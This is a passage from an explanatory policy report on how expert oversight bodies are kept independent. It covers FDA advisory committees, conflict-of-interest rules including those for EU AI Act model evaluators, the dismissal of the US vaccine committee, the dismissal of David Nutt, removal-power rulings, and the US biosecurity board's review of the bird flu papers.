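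As with the FBI's database board, high agreement does not prove influence. Daval and colleagues point out that the committees may persuade the agency, or may only predict what it would have done anyway. The agency may also arrange a meeting to favour the answer it wants.

The FDA does not have to consult its advisory committees, and committee meetings on drugs fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. According to research that Public Citizen cites, the FDA consulted a committee on 55% of the new drugs it approved in 2010 and 6% of those it approved in 2021. An agency can become less dependent on advisers by consulting them less often, even if it follows nearly all the advice it receives.

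### Aducanumab

The best-known case of the FDA overriding a committee concerns aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug. The drug removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Biogen stopped two large trials in March 2019 because an early analysis predicted that they would fail. More complete data later showed that patients on the high dose in one trial declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo. The other trial, which had the same design, showed no benefit.

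In November 2020 the FDA put four questions to its committee on nervous system drugs.

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the positive trial, taken alone, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does a smaller early trial support this? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence of an effect on the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Considering everything, can the positive trial serve as the main evidence? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

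The FDA approved aducanumab on June 7, 2021, through accelerated approval. This procedure lets a company sell a drug because of its effect on a measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, while another trial checks whether patients do benefit. For aducanumab, the measure was the amount of amyloid in the brain. At the committee's meeting the previous November, an FDA official had said that the agency was not using amyloid in this way, so the members never voted on the argument the FDA later used to approve the drug.

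Three members resigned within days: Joel Perlmutter, David Knopman and Aaron Kesselheim. Knopman had not voted, because he had helped run one of the trials and was recused from the meeting. He had publicly argued that the evidence was too weak, so the conflict rule excluded someone who knew the trial from the inside and disagreed with the company. Kesselheim co-wrote the 2023 study of committee votes, so he is both a party to this dispute and a researcher of it, but anyone can check the study's counts against the FDA's minutes.

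The FDA could defend its decision because patients had no treatment that acted on the underlying disease, and officials thought that removing amyloid would probably help them. In 2023 a committee unanimously supported lecanemab, another drug that removes amyloid, after a large trial found that it modestly slowed decline. The FDA's assumption about amyloid now looks more reasonable than it did in 2021, though the evidence for aducanumab itself is no stronger.

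The negative vote may still have mattered. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, limited coverage of aducanumab to patients in clinical trials, and the committee's public doubts probably made this restriction easier to justify. Sales were very low. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the follow-up trial. Public Citizen attributes the withdrawal to concerns about safety and effectiveness. Biogen denied this and said it wanted to spend the money on other Alzheimer's treatments.

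### Fewer committees and more hand-picked panels

The decline in meetings became much steeper in 2025. FDA committees met on 15 days, down from 41 in 2024, and the agency closed four of them. The National Center for Health Research's *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* records that one official told reporters committees were slow and costly and their members did not do their homework. The FDA's head of drugs wanted to stop asking committees about individual products and publish rejection letters instead. In KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*, Lurie objected that a rejection letter explains a decision already made, while a committee gives outsiders a say beforehand.

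McKenzie reports an investment bank's count in which the FDA went against three of its seven committee votes in 2025 (43%), compared with 16% between 2020 and 2024. Seven votes are too few to prove a change of policy, because at the earlier rate three or more disagreements would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

The FDA also began to hold "expert panels". According to *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements* (Craven, 2026), panel members appear once, give short individual presentations and do not vote, and nobody screens them for conflicts of interest beforehand. One panel in July 2025 discussed the warnings on hormone treatments for menopause. In November the FDA asked manufacturers to remove the warnings, and then-commissioner Marty Makary said the request was "based on" the panel.

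The FDA considers these panels to be outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act. A court ruled in 1993 that the Act applies to people who give advice as a group, and the panellists speak as individuals. Daval and Kesselheim call this a loophole and say that the agency picks speakers whose views it knows in advance. Kanter thinks the panels are probably unlawful but doubts that anyone has enough to gain from suing. An agency can reasonably invite people to present their opinions, but it should not then cite those opinions as if they were an independent committee's conclusions.

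The FDA's drug advisory committees resumed meeting on April 30, 2026, after a nine-month gap. BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’* (2026) is sceptical that the revival will last. Committees have since disagreed with both a drug company and the FDA's scientists. In July, one decided that Capricor had not proved the benefits of a cell therapy for a muscle-wasting disease (Fidler, 2026, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*). The next day, another supported a melanoma drug despite the FDA scientists' doubts (Gardner, 2026, *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel*).

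The July meeting on peptides was more worrying. These are unapproved drugs popular with followers of Kennedy, the health secretary. The committee included experts who promote them, according to Perrone (2026), in *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*, and FDA staff raised concerns internally about conflicts. The members narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides despite little evidence that they were safe or effective (Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). A committee with open meetings, declarations of interest and votes can still be a poor check if the person who wants a particular answer also chooses the members. Conflict rules mostly cover money and do little to prevent this kind of political capture.

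### The cost of excluding conflicted experts

The voting bias that Pham-Kanter found is one argument for strict exclusion, and public trust is another. Patients cannot tell whether a paid consultant voted honestly, and a company's opponents will cite the payment either way. In April 2025, Makary gave low public trust as a reason for removing industry representatives from committees where the law allowed it.

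The argument against excluding experts with financial ties is that they often gain their expertise and their ties from the same work. Companies pay for most drug trials, so the specialists who know a new treatment best have often run a trial of it. The Searle Civil Justice Institute, which set up a task force on the question, notes that the qualifications that committees look for in experts also tend to create their ties. Exclusion can even protect a company from its critics, as Knopman's recusal shows. In principle, a firm could disqualify a likely opponent by offering them a small consulting job.

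GAO's figures suggest that the shortage is real but varies by committee. Between June 2018 and September 2024, the drug committees that do not handle opioids sent 2,566 invitations to members. These led to 123 recusals (about 5%) and 51 waivers. The cancer committee had 57 of the recusals and 24 of the waivers. Conflicts probably exclude more people than these figures show, because the FDA may never invite people whose conflicts it already knows about.

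In a survey of current and former committee members, respondents overwhelmingly wanted specialists with conflicts of interest to be able to take part without voting (Citeline's *Current, Former US FDA Advisory Committee Members' Reform Idea*). The committee would keep most of their knowledge. But a respected specialist can still persuade the voting members, so they have to know about the conflict before the specialist speaks.

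### Comparing the remedies

Recusal takes little effort, is easy to understand, and works well when a field has plenty of experts. It depends on clear criteria and on honest declarations, which the FDA does not verify. The FDA withdrew its guidance on financial conflicts in 2019 and had not replaced it by March 2026, more than 13 years after Congress required new guidance. Members and the public therefore cannot tell whether the agency treats similar cases alike.

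In 2007, Congress capped the number of waivers the FDA could grant, with a limit that tightened each year, and it removed the cap in 2012. Two studies that GAO cites found that waivers became rarer after the cap. They stayed rare after its repeal, at no more than about 4% of meeting participants in any year from 2015 to 2024. This suggests that the FDA could find enough people without conflicts for most meetings once it had to look. But a cap doesn't distinguish specialists who can't be replaced from those who are merely convenient, so requiring officials to publish their reasons for each waiver seems better. The same requirement should apply to authorisations for appearance issues.

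Full-time staff, like those of the Office of Technology Assessment, can give up all outside income, but they cost more and may still be thinking about their next job. According to BioSpace, over half of the FDA's senior leaders left in about a year, and many went to drug companies. The FDA officials who made the decision on aducanumab were also full-time. A cooling-off period after staff leave addresses the influence of future jobs more directly than one before they join, although it makes recruitment harder.

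Mixed membership relies on people with different interests checking each other, so it is most convincing when members' interests differ. A member's label can be misleading, as with the patient representatives who have links to industry-funded groups.

A founder could combine these methods by having paid staff prepare the evidence, giving votes only to members without current ties to the company under review, and questioning specialists who have conflicts of interest in public hearings. Someone other than the official who will use the advice should choose at least some members.

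### Europe's rules for people who test AI models

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate general-purpose AI models. Under a draft regulation of March 2026, the Commission would have to consider, among other things, whether an expert had held contracts with AI companies in the previous 12 months.

Writing for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, Uuk argued in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) that the draft's conflict-of-interest rules were weaker than those of comparable EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency restricts experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years, and its rules also cover consultancy and unpaid advisory roles. The European Food Safety Authority asks for declarations of interests covering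 five years. The Commission adopted the final text, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), on July 20, and it came into force on August 10.

| Experts | Period covered | Effect of a tie | Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA committees | Mainly current interests | Recusal, unless the FDA waives it | Confidential, but waivers are public |
| European Medicines Agency | Three years for industry jobs | Restrictions on the expert's role | Public |
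| European Food Safety Authority | Five years | The expert must declare it | Public |
| Evaluators under the EU AI Act | At least 12 months for contracts | The Commission takes it into account | Required |

The two EU regimes differ in what they require as well as in the period they cover (one year versus three). The medicines agency's rule restricts what a person may do, while the AI regulation only lists factors the Commission must consider when judging independence. In theory, an evaluator who left an AI company six months ago could therefore test that company's model. However, the words "at least" allow the Commission to look back further than a year.

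The adopted text meets some of Uuk's objections. Experts must now declare their interests and stay independent throughout their appointment, and the Commission may dismiss them if a change of circumstances puts their independence in serious doubt. But no past tie automatically excludes an expert, and the article on experts does not require the Commission to publish their declarations. The article does not mention research grants, although its reference to shared "resources" might cover free computing power. It also does not stop evaluators from taking a job with the company they evaluated, which Uuk wanted to forbid for 12 months.

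Uuk proposed delaying the medicines agency's rule because so few people can evaluate advanced models. Until August 2028, experts could come directly from AI companies, as long as they had no current ties. After that, a conflict with any AI company in the previous 12 months would exclude them. The Commission would also consider ties from the two years before those 12 months, but only to the company whose model they were testing.

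Current interests deserve stricter treatment from the start than past employment. An engineer who still owns shares in a former employer has a reason to want its model to pass and to be harsh on its rivals, however long ago the job ended. Selling the shares would remove that motive and let the committee keep using the engineer's knowledge. A long waiting period could lose that knowledge. A drug specialist who waits three years is still a specialist, but an engineer who leaves an AI company and waits three years may know little about its current models.

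Nobody yet knows whether former employees of an AI company judge its models more favorably than other evaluators do. Researchers could find out, as they did for drugs, if the Commission published each evaluator's ties and findings together.

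## Protecting members and charters from dismissal and lapse

The founder of an oversight body who has recruited independent members still has to consider who will later appoint, keep or replace members. An appointer who dislikes the body's findings seldom needs to repeal the law that created it, because there are easier ways to change or stop its advice.

The simplest way to control an expert body is to dismiss its members, as the US health secretary did with the vaccine advisory committee in 2025. An appointer can also fill a body with like-minded people as terms run out. In February 2004, George W. Bush's White House did not reappoint two members of the President's Council on Bioethics, the cell biologist Elizabeth Blackburn and the ethicist William May, which technically was not a dismissal. Both had often disagreed with the council's conservative majority about embryo research. The White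 House named three new members whose views were closer to the president's. The chairman, Leon Kass, denied any political motive.

If a body needs a new charter every two years, whoever appoints it can end it by letting the old charter lapse, as happened to the forensic science commission in 2017. An agency can also stop asking for advice, as the FDA largely did with its drug committees, or leave posts empty, as at the US centre for testing AI models, which has no permanent head.

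### The dismissal of the vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, on who should receive which vaccines. Congress has attached legal consequences to this advice. For example, most insurers must cover recommended vaccines at no cost to the patient, and a federal programme buys them for children whose families might not be able to afford them.

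On June 9, 2025, Kennedy dismissed all 17 members over alleged conflicts of interest, saying only a clean sweep would restore public trust. His department also noted that the Biden administration had appointed every member, 13 of them in 2024, so the new administration could not have chosen a majority until 2028. The complaint about conflicts was weak by then, since a study in *JAMA* found only about 5% of members had reported one in 2024.

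Kennedy named eight replacements two days later, and others in September, January and February. Choosing members had previously taken about two years and included a public call for candidates and a review by a steering committee. The new search took less than four months even on the most generous reading, according to *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) by Brian Murphy, the federal judge who heard medical groups’ lawsuit against Kennedy. The health department also removed medical societies from the working groups that review evidence for the committee, calling them special interests.

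Vaccine recommendations then changed quickly, and two of the largest changes did not come from the committee.

| Date | Change | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | No COVID vaccine recommendation for pregnant women; individual decisions for healthy children | Kennedy and the CDC, without the old committee |
| June 2025 | Advice against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative | New committee |
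| September 2025 | COVID vaccination becomes an individual decision; advice against a combined measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox shot for young children | New committee |
| December 2025 | Hepatitis B vaccination at birth becomes an individual decision if the mother tests negative | New committee, by 8 votes to 3 |
| January 2026 | Routine childhood vaccinations cut from 17 to 11 | Acting CDC director, without the new committee |

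The acting director relied for the January change on advice from the heads of NIH, the FDA and the Medicare agency, and on a comparison with other countries that President Trump had ordered. The department did not consult the committee, even though Kennedy had by then chosen all its members. The previous CDC director, Susan Monarez, lost the job in August 2025. She told the Senate that Kennedy had demanded a promise to approve the committee's recommendations in advance, which Kennedy denied.

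### The lawsuit and the committee's position in late 2026

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other groups had sued in July 2025. On March 16, 2026, Murphy blocked the January schedule, the three committee votes the groups had challenged and the appointment of 13 of the 15 members. The order is preliminary and applies while the case continues.

Murphy blocked the January schedule because the laws on private insurance, Medicaid, veterans' care and children's vaccines all name the committee, which would be pointless if the CDC could ignore it. The government's lawyer had argued that courts could not review vaccine advice, even if the secretary told people to get a shot that would give them measles.

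Murphy's ruling on the appointments relied on the Federal Advisory Committee Act's requirement of fair balance. At least six members appeared to have no expertise in vaccines, and three more had too little. But the order also suspended four members whose expertise Murphy had not questioned, which became a problem on appeal.

The ruling did not reinstate the 17 dismissed members. It left the committee without a quorum, the minimum number of members it needs to vote, and seasonal guidance and decisions on new vaccines stalled, as Reuters' *COVID Shots, Newer Vaccines in Limbo After Court Dinged Kennedy’s Advisory Panel* (2026) describes. In the Justice Department's *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (2026), government lawyers blamed Judge Murphy, writing that he had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". BioWorld (2026) points out that Kennedy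 could have appointed qualified people or called a meeting of the officials whose jobs make them committee members. Instead, he tried to change the charter and appealed.

The government appealed only the block on appointments. At a hearing on October 6, the chief appeals judge said Murphy had not explained why the law allowed or justified the block (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). The committee had not met since the March ruling, and its October meeting was also likely to be cancelled. No appeal ruling had been reported by early December.

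Other organisations have partly taken over the committee's role. The pediatrics academy published its own schedule in August 2025, and its 2026 version covers 18 diseases, according to YubaNet. Kennedy warned doctors that the federal law shielding them from liability did not cover advice that differed from the CDC's list. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue joint recommendations, and several north-eastern states did the same. Florida's government, by contrast, announced a plan to end school vaccine requirements. The main association of health insurers promised that until the end of 2026 its members would cover everything the committee had recommended by September 1, 2025.

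These substitutes preserved much of the earlier advice, but the official guidance a family gets now depends on where they live. The substitutes also cannot stand in for the committee where laws refer to it.

### Should a new government be able to replace its advisers?

The best argument for Kennedy's right to dismiss the committee is that voters had chosen a new government, but the previous administration had appointed every member. The committee's advice also determines what insurers must pay for, so somebody the voters can remove should be responsible for it. If a future administration inherited a committee that Kennedy had filled, many of his critics would probably want it replaced too.

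The critics answer that an elected government can reject advice without replacing the people who gave it. In September 2021 the CDC director overruled the committee and recommended COVID boosters for workers at high risk of infection. The public knew who had made the decision and could compare the committee's vote with the director's reasons. When a government replaces the members to get different advice, it is harder to tell who is responsible, because the new policy appears to come from the experts.

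But rejecting advice is not always enough. On Murphy's reading, the CDC has to consider the committee's advice before it changes the schedule, so a government that wants to withdraw an old recommendation may need the committee to review it again. The government should be able to require that review and to fill seats as they fall vacant, neither of which would have required dismissing 17 people at once.

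### Presidential councils on science and bioethics

Presidents have often replaced their own advisers, and few people object when an advisory body serves only the president. President Truman set up a science advisory committee in 1951, and Eisenhower moved it into the White House after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. The committee's relations with the president broke down under Nixon. In 1970 Richard Garwin, a physicist on the committee, testified in Congress against the supersonic airliner that Nixon wanted to build. Other members opposed Nixon's missile defence plans. After winning re-election, Nixon accepted the members' routine letters of resignation in early 1973 and appointed no successors. The White House science office closed the same year.

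Nixon's complaint was reasonable, because a president needs to speak frankly with advisers, and that is difficult if they may testify against the president's policy a month later. But Garwin's testimony concerned public spending, and Congress also needed to know whether the aircraft was worth funding.

Congress restored the science office by law in 1976, but the committee's present successor, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, dates from 1990 and still depends on an executive order that presidents renew every two years. *Public advocates, private advisors* (Evans and Matthews, 2024) shows that the council works closely with the White House, and one former member called it a "reflection of the executive branch". The president's science adviser chairs or co-chairs it, and under the first President Bush, the chairman showed draft reports to cabinet members before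 settling the recommendations.

Every president since Truman has had some version of this committee, so in that sense it is durable. It lasts because each president can choose the members, set the agenda and decide how much attention to give it. In the first Trump administration, the council had no members until October 2019. Evans and Matthews find that the council has given presidents substantive advice but has also lent public support to decisions they had already made. A president can use such a council well, but it cannot be relied on to publish what the president does not want to hear.

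Bioethics councils have had shorter lives.

| Body | Created by | Years | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects | Congress | 1974–1978 | Its legal term ran out |
| President's Commission on ethics in medicine | Congress | 1978–1983 | Its legal term ran out |
| Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee | Congress | 1985–1989 | Party deadlock over abortion |
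| National Bioethics Advisory Commission | Clinton | 1995–2001 | Charter expired under Bush |
| President's Council on Bioethics | George W. Bush | 2001–2009 | Obama's White House closed it early |
| Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues | Obama | 2009–2017 | Ended with Obama's presidency |

When Obama's staff closed Bush's bioethics council in June 2009, its charter had about three months left. A spokesman said the president wanted a body that offered practical policy options rather than philosophical discussion. Neither Trump, in his first term, nor Biden created a successor to Obama's commission. Bioethics councils may be especially likely to be closed or not replaced because their central disputes, over abortion and embryos, also divide the parties, and a president has little reason to keep a council that a rival chose for its moral views.

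### The dismissal of David Nutt

Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs has a much firmer legal basis. A 1971 Act requires ministers to consult it before they change a drug's legal class, which determines the maximum penalties. In 2008 the council advised the government to leave cannabis in the lowest class, and in early 2009 it advised moving ecstasy down from the highest. Ministers rejected both recommendations.

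The council's chairman, the psychopharmacologist David Nutt, continued the argument in public. In an article in January 2009 he compared the risks of ecstasy with those of horse riding, and the home secretary, Jacqui Smith, demanded an apology. In a lecture published that October, Nutt argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy and criticised the decision on cannabis. Smith's successor, Alan Johnson, dismissed him on October 30. Johnson said that nobody could be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy.

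Johnson did not object to the council's advice or try to prevent its publication. A minister can also fairly expect a chairman to accept that political decisions depend on more than scientific evidence. But Nutt was speaking as an academic about his own research, and the council did not pay him. Nobody had agreed beforehand what a chairman could say, so other members had to guess which remarks might get them dismissed.

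Five of them resigned within two weeks. Two more left in spring 2010, partly because they thought ministers were rushing the council into supporting a ban on mephedrone, a stimulant. One was the veterinary member, Polly Taylor. The 1971 Act required the council to include a vet, so her departure briefly raised doubts about whether it could lawfully advise on the ban. This requirement was meant to guarantee expertise, but it also gave a single member some bargaining power. Parliament removed the list of required professions in 2011.

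In March 2010 the government published principles for its dealings with scientific advisers. Advisers may publish their research and speak to the media, as long as they make clear in what capacity they are speaking. They should also respect ministers' right to decide. A minister inclined to reject a committee's advice should normally meet its chair first, and the government should explain its reasons in public. A 2011 protocol set out how the drugs council and the home secretary would work together.

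These rules would have helped Nutt to argue against the dismissal but would not have prevented it. They also did little to stop the political vetting of candidates for appointment, over which another member, the criminologist Alex Stevens, resigned in protest in 2019. Ministers can still ignore the council's advice, as they did in 2023 when they banned possession of nitrous oxide (laughing gas) for recreational use.

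### What US law allows

The US president now has wide legal power to dismiss members of bodies that carry out the law. The latest ruling is the Supreme Court's six-to-three decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026. In March 2025 President Trump had dismissed two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. A statute allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Trump alleged none of these.

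The Court ruled that this protection was unconstitutional, reasoning that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, so the president must be able to remove anyone who exercises it. The majority overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that Congress had relied on when creating many independent agencies. Chief Justice John Roberts argued that protecting officials from removal blurs responsibility, whereas under a single president voters know "whom to blame—and whom to fire".

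FedManager's *Supreme Court Narrows 90-Year-Old Limits on Presidential Removal Power* quotes Rebecca Slaughter, one of the dismissed commissioners, as saying the ruling would let presidents replace watchdogs with "lapdogs". Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the decision gave the president more power than ever before. Its effects reach well beyond the FTC, as members of at least eight independent agencies had sued over their removal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*.

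The ruling does not cover every agency. The Supreme Court said that an agency with no executive power need not be under the president's control, and that Congress may create independent agencies to help it with its own functions, with investigating and informing as possible examples. It also left open the position of the Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates. The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court kept Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook in office while her lawsuit continues. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) explains that the administration had not given Cook a chance to answer the accusations against her.

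An earlier case, *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (June 2025), matters nearly as much for expert panels. Employers argued that the Preventive Services Task Force had too much power for a panel whose members the Senate had not confirmed. The Court rejected this because the health secretary can dismiss the members at will and block their recommendations. The Task Force's recommendations therefore kept their legal effect on insurance only because the secretary controls its members, even though the statute says they should be independent.

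Congress is least able to protect a body's members from dismissal when the body has the most power. A US body that could block the release of an AI model would almost certainly exercise executive power, so the president could dismiss its members at will. Congress could probably protect the members of a body that only studied models and reported to Congress. A purely advisory committee inside an executive agency is an intermediate case, and the Court has not said whether Congress can protect its members.

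### Which protections work

Fixed terms protect members only if the appointer is willing to wait for the terms to end. FTC commissioners had staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three of the five could come from one party (Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026), but neither rule prevented the dismissals. Staggering is still useful because it removes a good excuse for dismissing members. If a sixteen-member committee had four-year terms and four ended each year, a new government would fill half the seats within two years without dismissing anyone. The vaccine committee's appointments were spread far less evenly. Terms should also be non-renewable, so that no member has to please the appointer to stay, as Blackburn and May would have had to do.

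A rule that members can be removed only for cause is the most direct protection, but American law doesn't allow it for bodies with executive power. Other countries can still use it, and so can the US Congress for its own advisers. The rule has to define the permitted causes, because if "loss of confidence" is one of them, a minister can dismiss a chairman for giving a lecture. A requirement to state the reasons and hear the member's answer would also help. Cook stayed in office because there had been no such hearing.

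Letting outside academies nominate candidates makes packing harder. Similarly, US pesticide law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to choose its scientific advisory panel from people nominated by NIH and the National Science Foundation. The president controls both agencies, so an independent academy would be a better choice. But academies have their own preferences, including for established scientists, and an appointer can still reject a list or leave seats empty. The founding law could give a seat to the academy's first choice if the appointer has not acted within, say, 90 days, though for a US body with executive power, that might breach the Constitution's rules on appointments.

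Cross-party appointment worked for the Office of Technology Assessment for two decades. Congress copied the office's board for the Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee in 1985, but the twelve members of Congress on the new board took more than two years to agree on the committee's membership, then deadlocked over abortion, and the committee met only twice. Splitting a board evenly between the parties protects a body from control by one party but lets either party block its work. An even split suits subjects on which the parties do not already have fixed positions, and it needs a way to break ties.

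Of these protections, duties to consult have the best record. The British drugs council has survived more than fifty years and a mass resignation because ministers need its advice before they can act. Murphy blocked the January vaccine schedule on the basis of the same kind of duty. Detailed rules on balance and recruitment also helped the plaintiffs, but the executive can change such rules by itself. In December 2025, the agency that administers the Federal Advisory Committee Act stopped requiring committees to have a plan for balanced membership.

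Requiring officials to answer advice in writing makes the advice embarrassing to ignore, even when ignoring it is legal. The 1974 law that created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects required the health secretary to publish the commission's recommendations, invite comments and then either act or give reasons for refusing, within fixed deadlines. The commission's work became the basis of the American rules on human experiments. This was not due to the deadlines alone, because the subject was unusually urgent after the revelation that government doctors had left Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis.

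A duty to consult a body can also do harm if that body stops working. Congress gave the vaccine committee a role in several laws but left its membership to the health secretary, and provided no substitute if it lost its quorum. A founding law should specify what happens when seats are empty or a charter expires. Existing recommendations could stay in force, the remaining members could meet with a smaller quorum, and an outside academy could answer urgent questions until the appointer fills the seats. The charter could also continue until the legislature votes to end it. With these rules in place, an appointer would gain much less by leaving seats empty or letting the charter expire.

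## Securing information and the right to publish

Even members who are well chosen and hard to dismiss can judge only the information they are given. The RAC reviewed Jesse Gelsinger's trial in 1995 and never learned that its design had changed afterwards. Publishing is risky when a body studies dangerous capabilities, because a full account of how to cause harm may help someone do it. But if the body publishes nothing, officials can ignore its findings without anyone noticing.

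The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) has faced both problems. It advises the government on dual-use research, meaning biological research that could help medicine but also help someone make a weapon.

### A board for research that could be misused

After someone mailed anthrax to members of Congress and news organisations in 2001, the United States expanded its biodefence research. The number of laboratories studying dangerous pathogens more than tripled, to 1,500, according to Reuters. The government announced a biosecurity board in March 2004 (Miller, *New US board for biosecurity*) as part of a voluntary system of guidelines, with no penalties for researchers who ignored them. The health department named 24 members in June 2005 (HHS, 2005), and they met the next day.

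NIH provided the board's staff, and an NIH officer called its meetings and approved the agendas. NIH also funded much of the research whose risks the board was supposed to consider.

### Two bird flu papers

In autumn 2011 the board reviewed two unpublished papers on whether bird flu could become able to spread between mammals. Ron Fouchier led one study in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin, both with NIH money. In December the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions, to warn the world about a possible pandemic, but leave out details that would let someone repeat the work.

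That compromise required a system for giving the missing details to health officials who needed them, and none existed. NIH concluded that nobody could build one quickly, if at all. The World Health Organization (WHO) worried that countries facing outbreaks would lose important information. At a WHO meeting in February 2012, the researchers presented further data and clarified their results, then revised both papers.

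The health department reconvened the board in a closed session on March 29 and 30. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and a vote of 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some corrections. The majority thought the revised papers would not help anyone do harm in the near term and might help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper could be used directly to do harm and that existing surveillance was too weak to benefit from it soon.

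In its findings, the board asked Fouchier for scientific clarifications and warned against adding more dangerous information, but the majority wanted the data and methods published. Both papers appeared within three months. The findings do not support a later Reuters report that the board had persuaded the researchers to omit key details.

A good adviser should respond to new evidence, as the board did when it reversed its advice. But its December advice had already caused an international dispute. If the board had been able to question the authors more fully in the autumn, it might have needed only one decision.

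### A complaint from inside the board

One of the six dissenters, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, wrote to NIH that the agenda and speakers had been "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". The letter leaked in April, and CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) summarises it. (Osterholm directs the research centre that publishes CIDRAP's news.)

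Osterholm complained that the experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves and so had a stake in the outcome. He also said the classified security briefing was nearly useless and ignored the risk from careless scientists. Fouchier had told the meeting about another result that was not in the paper, and Osterholm expected it to bring the same argument back to the board.

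Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible for science policy, rejected the charge. CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reports that she said NIH had sent members the draft agenda a week earlier and found no comments from Osterholm. Other members had called the security briefing thorough. Osterholm said he had tried to get more flu experts invited, but Patterson said NIH had received no such suggestions.

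Nobody outside the closed session can settle this. Osterholm had lost the vote and Patterson was defending NIH, so neither was neutral. A fairer agenda would have produced a majority against Fouchier's paper only if it had changed the votes of at least four of the twelve supporters. That is possible, but it is a large effect to attribute to the choice of speakers.

Even if Patterson was right on every point, NIH could not convincingly show that the meeting was fair, because it had funded the studies, written the agenda and invited the speakers. A founder could avoid this problem by letting a small group of members, say three, add a witness or an agenda item without the agency's consent.

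### New members, new advice and an uncertain status

The board met once more in 2012 and then not for almost two years, although its charter called for two meetings a year. Reuters interviewed seven current and former members, reviewed agency documents, and found that NIH had narrowed the board's duties. A former member said NIH had not followed through on requests to study controversial subjects. Osterholm said NIH had cancelled three telephone meetings about weighing the risks of experiments against their benefits. NIH replied that the board had not met because nobody needed it to.

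In July 2014 NIH told 11 of the US biosecurity board's 23 voting members that it would replace them. According to CIDRAP's *Wholesale roster change coming for US biosecurity board*, they were the last of the original members, and NIH called the change routine rotation. That is a reasonable explanation for replacing any one member after nine years, but replacing nearly half the voting members at once removed much of the board's experience. The news also came just after safety lapses at federal laboratories involving anthrax, bird flu and smallpox.

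Richard Ebright, a biologist and critic of risky pathogen research, said the intention was obviously to end review of such work. That October, the government paused funding for some experiments on flu and related viruses and asked the board how to assess them, which does not fit his claim well. But the White House announced that process, so it is weak evidence of what NIH had wanted.

The board then had some of its clearest influence. In 2016 it proposed extra federal oversight for a small group of experiments that could produce a pandemic pathogen, which it called "gain-of-function research of concern". According to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a policy followed in 2017 under which departments were to review such proposals before funding them. The board recommended changes to the system in March 2023, and a new government-wide policy came out the next year. The board did best when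 the government had already decided it wanted advice on general policy.

Over the same period, the staff support estimated in NSABB's charters fell from the equivalent of four full-time people in 2012 to 1.5 in 2016 and 0.2, or about one day a week, in 2024.

In May 2025 President Trump's order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* assigned the White House science office to produce a new policy on dangerous biological research. The order did not mention the board. The resulting *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* came out in July 2026, more than ten months late. It bans federal money for the most dangerous experiments and sends borderline proposals to a new review body, and it does not mention the board either. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*,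 microbiologists' main professional society objected that the ban's broad categories would hamper the country's response to outbreaks.

Federal law has required the board since 2022, so the order could not abolish it. But its charter was due to expire in April 2026 unless the health department renewed it, and in September NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* page still showed the old charter. The page listed five voting members, out of a possible 25, and no meeting since November 2024. The board's last assignment was to advise on AI models that could help design dangerous organisms. That assignment was tied to the 2024 policy, which the new policy replaces, and the White House science office now plans to follow the subject through a group of government officials.

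### Four separate powers

Founders often promise an oversight body "access" or "independence" without specifying what it may do when someone refuses to cooperate. The board's history suggests distinguishing four powers, because having one does not make up for lacking another.

| Power | What the board had | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| To demand information | None; researchers and agencies chose what to show it | It gave its first advice on the bird flu papers before seeing data that helped to change its mind |
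| To start an inquiry unasked | None; NIH controlled its meetings and agendas | Members could not get controversial subjects studied |
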